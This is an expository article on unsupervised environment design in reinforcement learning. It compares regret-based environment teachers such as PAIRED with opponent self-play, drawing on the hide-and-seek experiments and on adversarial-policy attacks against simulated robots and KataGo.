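# Environment-generating teachers as an alternative to opponent self-play

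## Background: self-play, environment teachers and regret

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a program, the teacher, picks or builds the tasks that an agent practises on and changes them as the agent improves. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It already had a well-known source of increasingly hard practice in opponent self-play, where the agent plays a competitive game against copies or past versions of itself. Both methods can keep an agent improving for a long time, but they probably teach different things, because an agent has a reason to learn about whatever it trains with, whether that is other players or mazes.

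The agent in training (the student) works in episodes, each a single run from a start to an end, such as one game or one maze. At every step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is often zero until the last step. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In practice a neural network computes it. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

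return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Training adjusts the network so that the expected return goes up.

The student often sees only part of its surroundings, which is called partial observability. In a maze, for example, it may see only a five-by-five patch of squares. It then needs memory, because the right move can depend on what it saw ten steps ago. Memory also matters for the whole comparison with self-play, because it lets the student infer things during an episode that it can't see, such as another player's plans or a hidden property of the maze.

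### Self-play and the autocurriculum

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one and so gets in the way, turns the puzzle into Go.

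The second player adds what is called an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because the learners themselves keep adapting. When one player changes strategy, the best reply changes too, so the other player has to discover a new strategy and learn to carry it out move by move. Once it has done so, the first player's strategy stops working and that player has to adapt in turn, so nobody has to design the next task. Self-play also keeps the opponent at about the right strength, because the opponent is a copy of the student. TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts, learned this way, and so did AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

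Self-play does not guarantee progress, because the challenges it produces can repeat in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock will meet scissors next, then paper, then rock again. Larger games contain such cycles too. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found them among versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Forgetting can produce the same result, because an old strategy can return once the student no longer remembers how to beat it.

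Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes two fixes for self-play. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all of the student's past versions, which prevents cycles but means the student plays many games against opponents too weak to learn from. Prioritized fictitious self-play weights each past version by a function of x, the student's chance of beating it. A weight of (1 − x)^p, with p above zero, favours the hardest opponents, while x(1 − x) favours evenly matched ones, peaking at x = 1/2. Some work on environment teachers also uses x(1 − x), with x as the share of attempts at a task that succeed.

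Leibo and colleagues think that self-play keeps producing new ideas in games as large as chess and Go. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that arms races like this yield limited innovation on their own, and that innovations seem to compound only outside two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. These views can be reconciled. Go is enormous, but a student that has played nothing else has met only one board, one set of rules and one way of winning.

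A wider range of tasks requires more environments, which are slow to make by hand. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They proposed putting more agents into the environment, while unsupervised environment design (UED) generates the environments automatically.

### An environment with free parameters

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) formalized UED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A task with partial observability is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the student observes in each state, a reward function and a discount factor. An underspecified POMDP (UPOMDP) adds a set Θ of free parameters that the designer leaves open. Choosing a particular setting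 θ gives a complete environment, which the literature calls a level.

In their maze environment, for example, the grid measures 15 squares by 15 with a wall around the border, which leaves 169 open squares. A level specifies where the student starts, where the goal lies and which squares hold walls, up to a maximum of 50. The walls alone can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁰ ways. In other UPOMDPs the parameters can change during the episode, for instance when they represent forces applied to a simulated robot's joints at each time step. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that the model covers nearly any virtual environment, since a program generates each one and Θ can represent whatever variables the program exposes.

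In the standard UPOMDP, the student does not observe θ. In a maze, for example, it sees walls as it reaches them but never receives the full layout or any information about why the maze has that layout.

A teacher, in this setting, is a rule Λ that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels:

Λ: Π → Δ(Θ)

Π is the set of possible policies and Δ(Θ) is the set of distributions over parameter settings, or over sequences of settings where parameters vary within an episode. The teacher supplies levels suited to the current student, the student trains on them, and the cycle repeats with the changed student. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a neural network that places walls one at a time, a fixed rule that scores random levels and keeps the best, and even a random number generator, which ignores the student. The idea also applies to language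 models that set their own tasks, as in Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

### What the teacher maximises

Teachers differ mainly in the quantity they try to maximize. V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and U(π, θ) is the value to the teacher of giving level θ to a student with policy π. Most of the early work uses one of three choices of U.

| Teacher | Objective U(π, θ) | Levels it favours |
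|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | C, a constant | None in particular |
| Minimax | −V(π, θ) | Those where the student scores lowest |
| Regret | max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ) | Those where the student falls furthest short of what is possible |

Regret is the best return that any policy could get on a level, minus the return that the student gets. A toy example with invented numbers shows how the teacher's objective affects the choice of levels. In an open room, the best possible return is 1.0 and the student gets 0.9. In a winding maze, the best is 0.8 and the student gets 0.2. In a third level, walls enclose the goal, so the best possible return and the student's return are both 0. Domain randomization gives each level equal weight. A minimax teacher picks the level with the enclosed goal, where the student scores worst and can learn nothing. A regret teacher picks the winding maze,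 where regret is 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the open room and 0 in the third level.

Dennis and colleagues found that both simpler teachers failed in their mazes. Random placement scattered blocks and rarely produced anything like a corridor, while the minimax teacher built mazes with unreachable goals. An impossible level always has zero regret because no other agent could have done better, so a teacher rewarded for regret gains nothing from building one.

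Rewarding the teacher for regret rules out impossible levels, but it doesn't explain why difficulty should rise in steps. A very hard maze that the student always fails might also have large regret. Dennis and colleagues' explanation depends on rewarding faster solutions more. Their students earn 1 − 0.9(M/T) for reaching the goal at step M of an episode with at most T steps. With a limit of 250 steps, reaching the goal in 10 steps earns about 0.96, and reaching it in 100 earns 0.64. Among the levels that the student fails, regret is therefore largest on the one with the shortest solution. The teacher should start with the easiest level the student can't solve and move on when the student has learned it. If the reward did not fall with time, this argument would not hold, since every solvable level that the student fails would have the same regret.

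### The decision rules behind the teachers

Each teacher has a counterpart in decision theory, in the study of choice under ignorance, where the chooser has no probabilities for the possible states of the world. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason: treat all states as equally likely and maximise the average. The minimax teacher corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, under which one picks the option with the best worst case. (The two names describe one contest from opposite sides, as the teacher minimises what the student maximises.) The regret teacher corresponds to Leonard Savage's rule of minimax regret. A student that follows it has the policy

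argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ]

which is to say, the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

Jiang illustrates regret with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The profits are in dollars.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
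| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

The medium order has the best average and the best worst case. Under minimax regret, the large order is the better choice, because a vendor with a medium order misses out on 250 dollars on a hot day, while a vendor with a large order never misses out on more than 200. Choosing by minimax regret therefore guards against missed opportunities as much as against losses.

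Dennis and colleagues use two small examples to argue for training with minimax regret. In the first, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, and policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A, giving up 100 points on one level to save one point on the other. In the second, a reliable policy earns 75 on each of five levels, and each of its five rivals earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. If 75 counts as a success, only the reliable policy succeeds on every level, but the rivals have a higher average, 80. Minimax regret picks B in the first example and the reliable policy in the second.

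They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, every return must count as either a success or a failure, with a gap between the two classes that is wider than the spread within either. Second, some policy must succeed on every solvable level. The proof is short. On each level, that policy's return is in the same class as the best achievable return, so its regret is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

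The theorem assumes that such an all-round policy exists, which is not always true. For example, a level might have two corridors that look identical, one leading to the goal and the other to a pit, with the level parameters determining which is which. Both versions of the level are solvable, but a student that can't see the parameters has no policy that solves both. Partial observability makes situations like this common, and the theorem gives no guarantee in them.

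### Equilibrium

Suppose the teacher and student adapt to each other in the same two corridors, with the goal worth 1 and the pit 0. If the teacher always puts the goal on the left, the student learns to go left and its regret falls to zero. The teacher then does better by moving the goal to the right, the student learns to go right, and the cycle repeats. The only stable arrangement is for each to choose sides with equal probability, which leaves an expected regret of one half.

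That arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with J for a player's expected payoff, π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i, and asterisks marking the equilibrium:

J(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative πᵢ

UED can be treated as a two-player zero-sum game in which the teacher's payoff is the student's regret and the student's payoff is the negative of that regret. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the student follows a minimax regret policy. This is the main theoretical attraction of regret teachers, but the result describes only the equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning among several agents may not converge, and the result does not imply that levels get harder in a helpful order during training. Minimax regret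 also depends only on the worst level for each policy, so it does not distinguish between two policies with the same largest regret, however much they differ on other levels.

Regret also has to be estimated in practice, because calculating it exactly requires the best possible policy for each level, and anyone who had that policy would have little need for training. PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues, rewards its teacher according to the performance gap between two students, while later methods estimate regret from a single student's record. Samvelyan calls misestimation a fundamental challenge for the field, since a teacher can end up favouring levels where the student does badly because of randomness alone.

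### Three meanings of modelling an opponent

In the game just described, the teacher is an opponent in the strict sense that it gains exactly what the student loses. The question of whether the student learns to model the teacher can mean three different things.

One is reading a player, which means inferring another agent's policy, goals or hidden information during an episode and acting on the inference. This is what researchers on multi-agent systems usually mean. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) covers methods that include estimating the probabilities of the other agent's actions, matching its behaviour to a list of known types, and reasoning recursively about what it believes about others. Matching to types allows fast adaptation if the true type, or a similar one, is on the list. If it isn't, the predictions can be wrong, and the agent can't tell from its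 beliefs that the list is at fault. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) describes an approach in which the agent, in effect, looks for the goal that would make its own policy produce the opponent's recent moves.

Self-play doesn't automatically reward reading an opponent. A student that always meets the same fixed opponent can learn the best reply by trial and error and store it in its network, so it has nothing to infer during play. Reading an opponent helps when opponents vary, when their behaviour reveals how they differ, and when enough of the episode remains to use that information.

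Another meaning is fitting the task distribution, or adapting to the statistics of the tasks that some other optimiser produces. If the teacher in the two-corridor example puts the goal on the left four times in five, the student will learn to turn left. This reflects the teacher's bias, but the student needs no concept of a teacher to learn it, and a random process with the same bias would have trained it identically. The levels that a curriculum supplies can also differ from those the student meets in deployment. Jiang calls this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift and proves that it can make the learned policy suboptimal when it affects something the student can't determine for itself at the time.

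The remaining meaning is representing a designer, which means treating the task as something made for a purpose and using that purpose to predict what the task contains. A person sitting an exam does this when they reason that a question with an obvious answer probably hides a trap. If the teacher's aim reverses and students are told that it now wants them to succeed, a student that represents a designer can change its predictions at once, while one that has only fitted the task distribution acts as before until new experience retrains it. Both students would do well on the teacher's original levels, so good results there can't distinguish them.

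### What to ask of each teacher

Three questions, then, apply to every pairing of a student with an opponent or a teacher:

1. Does the difficulty keep pace with the student?
2. Which kind of opponent modelling, if any, does the student's reward encourage?
3. What does the teacher's reward favour?

The evidence for the first has to show both that the levels are still changing and that the student is still solving them, since growing complexity or a steady success rate proves little alone. The important measure is movement along the learning frontier, the range of tasks that the student solves only sometimes or could soon learn to solve.

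The second depends largely on what happens during an episode. If another agent acts in the episode and its behaviour varies, the student can raise its return by inferring how that agent plays. If the teacher finishes its work before the episode starts, as a maze builder does, the student sees only the finished level. The student may still fit the task distribution, since any bias in the teacher's choices makes some guesses better than others. It is harder to reward the student for representing the designer, because knowing the designer's aim has to help in some way that familiarity with its past levels would not.

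The intended answer to the third question is usually "useful practice", which can be tested by looking for easier ways to earn the same reward. The minimax teacher found one by sealing the maze. Exact regret gives no reward for a sealed maze, but a teacher that uses estimated regret can still score well on levels where the estimate is too high.

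## Hide-and-seek: what competition between agents teaches

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with loose boxes and ramps. The agents earned reward only for hiding or finding, but over several hundred million games they developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies, some of which surprised the researchers. No teacher chose their tasks, so the experiment shows what competition provides that an environment teacher would have to replace.

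### The game and its six stages

Each game lasts 240 time steps and has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. A program lays out the walls and rooms at random. For the first 40% of the game the seekers can't move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange things. After that, each hider gets 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the reverse. An agent loses 10 points if it strays too far from the play area, and it gets no points for touching a box.

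An agent can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only its own team can undo the lock. It sees objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone and nothing blocks the view, so its network includes a memory. Hiders and seekers all use the same network, so each team always faces opponents that have trained as much as it has.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers could move and lock them there.

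Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, but at around 380 million games the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could push itself along, and carry the box with it, even when its feet were off the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything.

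The agents needed 132.3 million games (31.7 billion frames) to reach the fourth stage, the locked ramps. This took 34 hours on a large distributed system, for a network of only 1.6 million parameters. Runs that used a quarter as much experience per update never converged. Training also relied on a second network that estimated future rewards from the full state of the game, including what the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues hid that information from the second network, the agents never got past using ramps with the same amount of computing.

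So the difficulty kept pace with the agents for six stages. Baker and colleagues doubted that it would go further, because the game has a limited set of strategies. The progress also depended on varied rooms. With one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, all six stages appeared when the program randomised the walls. When the experimenters removed the walls and changed nothing else, only two stages appeared, and the hiders ended up running away with boxes as shields. Some of the progress that seems to come from competition therefore came from variety in the environment, which an environment teacher supplies.

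### What the agents could use elsewhere

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. In the simplest version, an agent that reaches a state S gets a bonus of 0.1/√N(S), where N(S) is the number of times it has visited that state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved the boxes a great deal. When it also included their rotation and velocity, or everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, box movement fell sharply because there were too many trivially new states to visit. A more elaborate method, random network distillation, did slightly better with the full observations. Exploration thus worked best when a person had chosen the interesting features in advance, which competition did not require. However, the measure was crude, since it covered only how far agents and boxes moved.

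The experimenters then gave the hide-and-seek agents some further training on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that had trained on the exploration bonus and agents that started from scratch.

| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
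| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, learned slightly more slowly |

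The last row shows that agents that had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games got no advantage when they had to build one around something else. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network had mixed its skills together in a way that made them hard to reuse, and that the gains on other tests came from general features of its perception.

Tests of the network at different stages fit that explanation. On the lock and return task, the sixth-stage network did 20% better than the first-stage one, so memory and navigation improved as the strategies advanced. On the two building tasks, the first-stage network, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as later ones. The network was excellent at counting objects at the first stage but then lost that skill. Each comparison uses three training runs, or six for the blueprint task, so the small differences are somewhat uncertain.

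All five tests involve a single agent, so they can't show whether hide-and-seek taught agents to model other players. The training gave them only a modest reason to learn this. Knowing where the seekers are is useful, but every opponent at a given moment runs the same network, so agents don't have to tell different types of player apart.

### Beaten by an opponent on the floor

A more direct way to find out what a self-play policy depends on is to train an opponent specifically to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots that other researchers had trained against random old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They froze each robot's policy (the victim) and trained a new opponent (the adversary) against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. A frozen victim is in effect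 part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that the runner was losing because it could see the adversary. To check, they replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value from a typical start. As one would expect, the blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time.

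So the runner had learned to rely on its opponent's posture, which was a useful guide only against the sort of opponents it had met in self-play. In the terms of the previous section, it had fitted a distribution of opponents instead of learning to read a player. A runner that could infer what its opponent was able to do would have noticed that a blocker lying on the floor could do little to stop it.

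Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, so the adversary wasn't winning just by being strange. It had found particular positions that harmed its victims' play. The attack had limits. In a sumo game between humanoids, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did worse still against four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer joint positions to manipulate.

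After practicing against the adversary, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but it forgot how to play against a normal blocker unless the practice included both opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but did so by lying where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that the extra practice had removed some of the runner's confusion.

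### The same weakness in Go

These robots were not especially good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether stronger players would be safer, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by searching ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

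A search needs a model of how the opponent will reply, and KataGo's search models the opponent as KataGo, which is sensible in self-play because it is true. To aid training, part of KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, but that opponent is KataGo itself. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary a different kind of search that used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so the adversary had an advantage KataGo lacked, a model of its actual opponent.

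The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The second adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting, and 72% at ten million visits. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This adversary lost to human amateurs, but a Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

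KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new adversaries could still beat the repaired program. One won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another used a bigger ring and won 56% against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

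They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with under 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The new adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection. The last adversary trained during those rounds did better against deep search, winning 42% at 65,536 visits. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mostly processes small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer. The new program still lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

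With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and they allow that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. Evidence from other competitive games is somewhat more hopeful. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained attackers that learned to imitate their opponent, and report that victims retrained against these attackers resisted attacks from other algorithms much better. Better resistance is an easier standard to meet than the one in the Go studies, where a defence fails if any newly trained attacker can win reliably.

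### Does progress need an opponent?

If self-play leaves such gaps, the case for it has to rest on the curriculum. Leibo and colleagues give the best-known argument that social interaction keeps a curriculum going. Because other agents keep changing which behaviour is rewarded, an agent explores simply by continuing to seek reward. They think evolution worked this way. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so created the conditions to which later species adapted.

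They argue that cooperation, like competition, creates new problems. A group that shares a fishery needs rules against overfishing, then someone to enforce the rules, then a way to make the enforcers do their job. On whether such curricula will produce enough variety, they answer "Perhaps not", and they suggest that humans escaped the usual cycles because culture preserves old discoveries. They conclude that research on individual abilities alone is probably incomplete, which is a much weaker claim than that progress requires a rival.

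The mechanism does not require an opponent. The environment has to change so that the old strategy earns less reward, and Leibo and colleagues accept that a curriculum set by researchers can do this. Their objection is the "problem problem", the difficulty of continually devising new tasks, and a program that generates environments answers much of it.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-ended progress without mentioning competition at all. They imagine an observer watching a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs, levels or policies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

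- Novelty: for any t and any T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition is that something harder to predict will always come later, and the second is that studying more of the past always helps to predict it. A television showing random static fails the first condition once the observer has learned what static is like. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help to predict the next one.

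"Learnable" here means predictable with study, not solvable with practice. A series of ever more inventive mazes with sealed goals could meet both conditions for someone studying mazes and still teach a student nothing. Hughes and colleagues add the missing requirement when they discuss how to generate tasks. They suggest that one promising route is to keep adjusting tasks so that they stay both challenging and learnable for the agent, and give UED as an example. They also list interaction among several agents as a route.

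Their examples suggest that the rules of a game eventually limit self-play, and that the free parameters Θ eventually limit environment generation. They count AlphaGo's self-play as open-ended, but its discoveries stay inside Go. Researchers have since tested this limit with language models in SPIRAL, which trains them on zero-sum games against themselves. They also discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants, with priority given to those it could learn most from. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month. They expect the same of POET, which evolves terrains alongside the agents that cross them, once the agents can handle every terrain its format can describe.

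An environment teacher could therefore satisfy the weaker claim, that progress needs a continuing supply of new and learnable tasks, for as long as Θ has useful levels left. From a seeker's side, the hiders in hide-and-seek resemble a minimax teacher that builds a level before the episode starts, because they do most of their building while the seekers can't move and they gain what the seekers lose. Both try to make the goal unreachable. The seekers probably kept learning because the hiders were slow to find a perfect shelter and, in small teams, often ran out of time to lock every box.

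In principle, a teacher that could set the positions and locks of the boxes could have given a lone seeker the same series of shelters. But to include hiders who react when the seeker gets in, the level has to contain other players, as in MAESTRO and XLand.

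## PAIRED: a teacher paid by the gap between two students

A teacher that builds levels needs some evidence that each level can be solved, because a student learns nothing from a level where every route to the goal is blocked. A hider in hide-and-seek has no such requirement and wins by sealing every entrance to its shelter. One early way to get this evidence was to make the teacher do each task first.

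Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one simulated body two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then hands over control. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice took a steps and Bob took b, their rewards (apart from a scaling factor) are:

Bob's reward = −b

Alice's reward = max(0, b − a)

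When Bob fails, b counts all the steps left in the episode. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice earns 60 if Bob fails a 10-step task but only 20 if he fails a 30-step task. Alice therefore does best by setting the shortest task that Bob can't complete. In a maze with a light switch and a locked door, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks involving one object, then two, then three.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at equilibrium Bob can get from any state to any other by the quickest route, if the environment is small and deterministic and both policies are simple lookup tables. They claim no such guarantee for neural networks. When they trained a simulated worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction, because her reward, like a regret teacher's, favours the single hardest task over a variety of hard tasks.

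Alice also can't move a wall, because she can only set tasks that she can do in the environment as it stands. In PAIRED, the teacher builds the environment. But the teacher doesn't walk through the mazes it builds, so PAIRED needs another agent to show that a route exists.

### Three networks and their rewards

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues train three networks together from random weights. The protagonist is the student whose final policy matters. The antagonist is a second student with the same kind of network. The adversary is the teacher, which builds the levels that both students play.

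In the maze experiments, the teacher places the starting position, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time. Its inputs are the unfinished maze, the step number and a list of random numbers that lets it vary its designs. The formal definition of a teacher also takes the student's policy as input, but PAIRED's teacher gets information about the students only through its reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that this makes the teacher slow to adapt.

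One round of training goes as follows:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The protagonist plays it several times.
3. The antagonist plays the same level several times.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and a reinforcement learning update adjusts each network.

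The protagonist and antagonist play separately, so neither can affect the other's return. Each still does best by scoring as highly as it can, and subtracting the other student's score only adds noise. In the runs that produced the most complex mazes, Dennis and colleagues gave both students the ordinary maze reward and used regret only for the teacher. For the tests on new mazes, they used students trained on regret.

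Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average because this made the teacher's reward less noisy. As a result, the teacher can receive a reward even when the students are equally good. Suppose that success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0, and that each student attempts a maze four times with a 50% chance of solving it each time. The antagonist has a 15/16 chance of succeeding at least once, so the teacher's average reward is about 0.44 (15/16 − 1/2). This reward is useful if the students are still learning the maze, but if success depends on luck, as with the two identical corridors described earlier, the teacher keeps receiving it while the students learn nothing.

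### Which maze the teacher prefers

The following example uses invented returns for four mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered by both students | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solved reliably only by the antagonist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Barely solved by the antagonist | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The teacher gets the most reward from the maze that the antagonist solves reliably and the protagonist usually fails. This result depends on the speed bonus. Under the maze reward described earlier, with a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in about 56 steps gets a return of 0.8, and one that takes about 167 steps gets 0.4.

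Without the speed bonus, every success would give a reward of 1, however long it took. If the protagonist's average of 0.1 came from succeeding once in eight attempts, its new average would be 0.125 and the teacher's reward would be 0.875. The teacher's reward for the barely solved maze would be 1, so it would choose that harder maze over the one the protagonist is starting to learn.

Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, explain the curriculum by assuming a perfect antagonist, which always gets the best possible return. A real antagonist starts out knowing as little as the protagonist, so a moderately hard maze that neither student can solve gives the teacher no reward, just like a sealed maze. Difficulty can rise only as fast as the antagonist improves, and the antagonist has to learn from the same mazes.

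### What the theorems require

The first theorem is the guarantee, described in the background section, that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. It holds when some policy can succeed on all of those levels and the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the range of rewards within either outcome.

The maze reward doesn't meet the condition about the gap. Failure gives a return of 0 and success gives anything from 0.1 to almost 1, so the gap between failure and the worst success is 0.1, while the spread among successes is about 0.9. A student that gives up on a maze where the best possible return is 0.2 has a regret of only 0.2 there. If every policy has a larger regret on some other maze, giving up on this one doesn't make the student any worse by the minimax regret standard. The speed bonus, which puts the curriculum in order, therefore also removes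 the guarantee.

By the second theorem, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and the teacher are jointly a best response to the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues prove this by treating the antagonist and the teacher as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist.

The joint condition matters because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one network changing alone. Suppose both students can cross an open room and do nothing else, and the teacher builds only open rooms. The teacher gains nothing by building a maze, since the antagonist would fail there too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes that never appear. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though both students are poor. But the teacher and antagonist would both gain if the teacher built a maze and the antagonist learned to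 solve it, so their current strategies are not a joint best response.

Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The two students in the open room meet that standard. In training, the teacher and antagonist share a reward, but each network updates separately.

There is also no proof that training reaches either kind of equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that the theory describes players choosing from a finite list of policies, whereas PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks. Regret as a function of those weights has many peaks and valleys, so the minimax theorem doesn't hold, and they consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely.

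### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes, a minimax teacher, and a minimax method that used small populations of teachers and students as a stand-in for POET. In these runs, only PAIRED's teacher kept building mazes with longer routes to the goal, and its students learned to solve them. The average solved route was about 15 steps.

They then tested the students on human-designed mazes without further training. They trained each method with five random seeds and gave each trained student ten attempts at each maze.

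| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts but only five training runs, so a rate of 40% could mean that two students always succeeded and three always failed. Jaques and Dennis later wrote that PAIRED was the only method that solved these two mazes, which doesn't match the 10% for minimax.

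A bigger problem with the comparison is that the random mazes had a budget of 25 walls while PAIRED's teacher had 50, as Jiang and colleagues report. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than random placement. They also ran each method ten times with 25 walls. In those runs, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.4 for random placement, although PAIRED was slightly ahead on Labyrinth (0.3 against 0.2).

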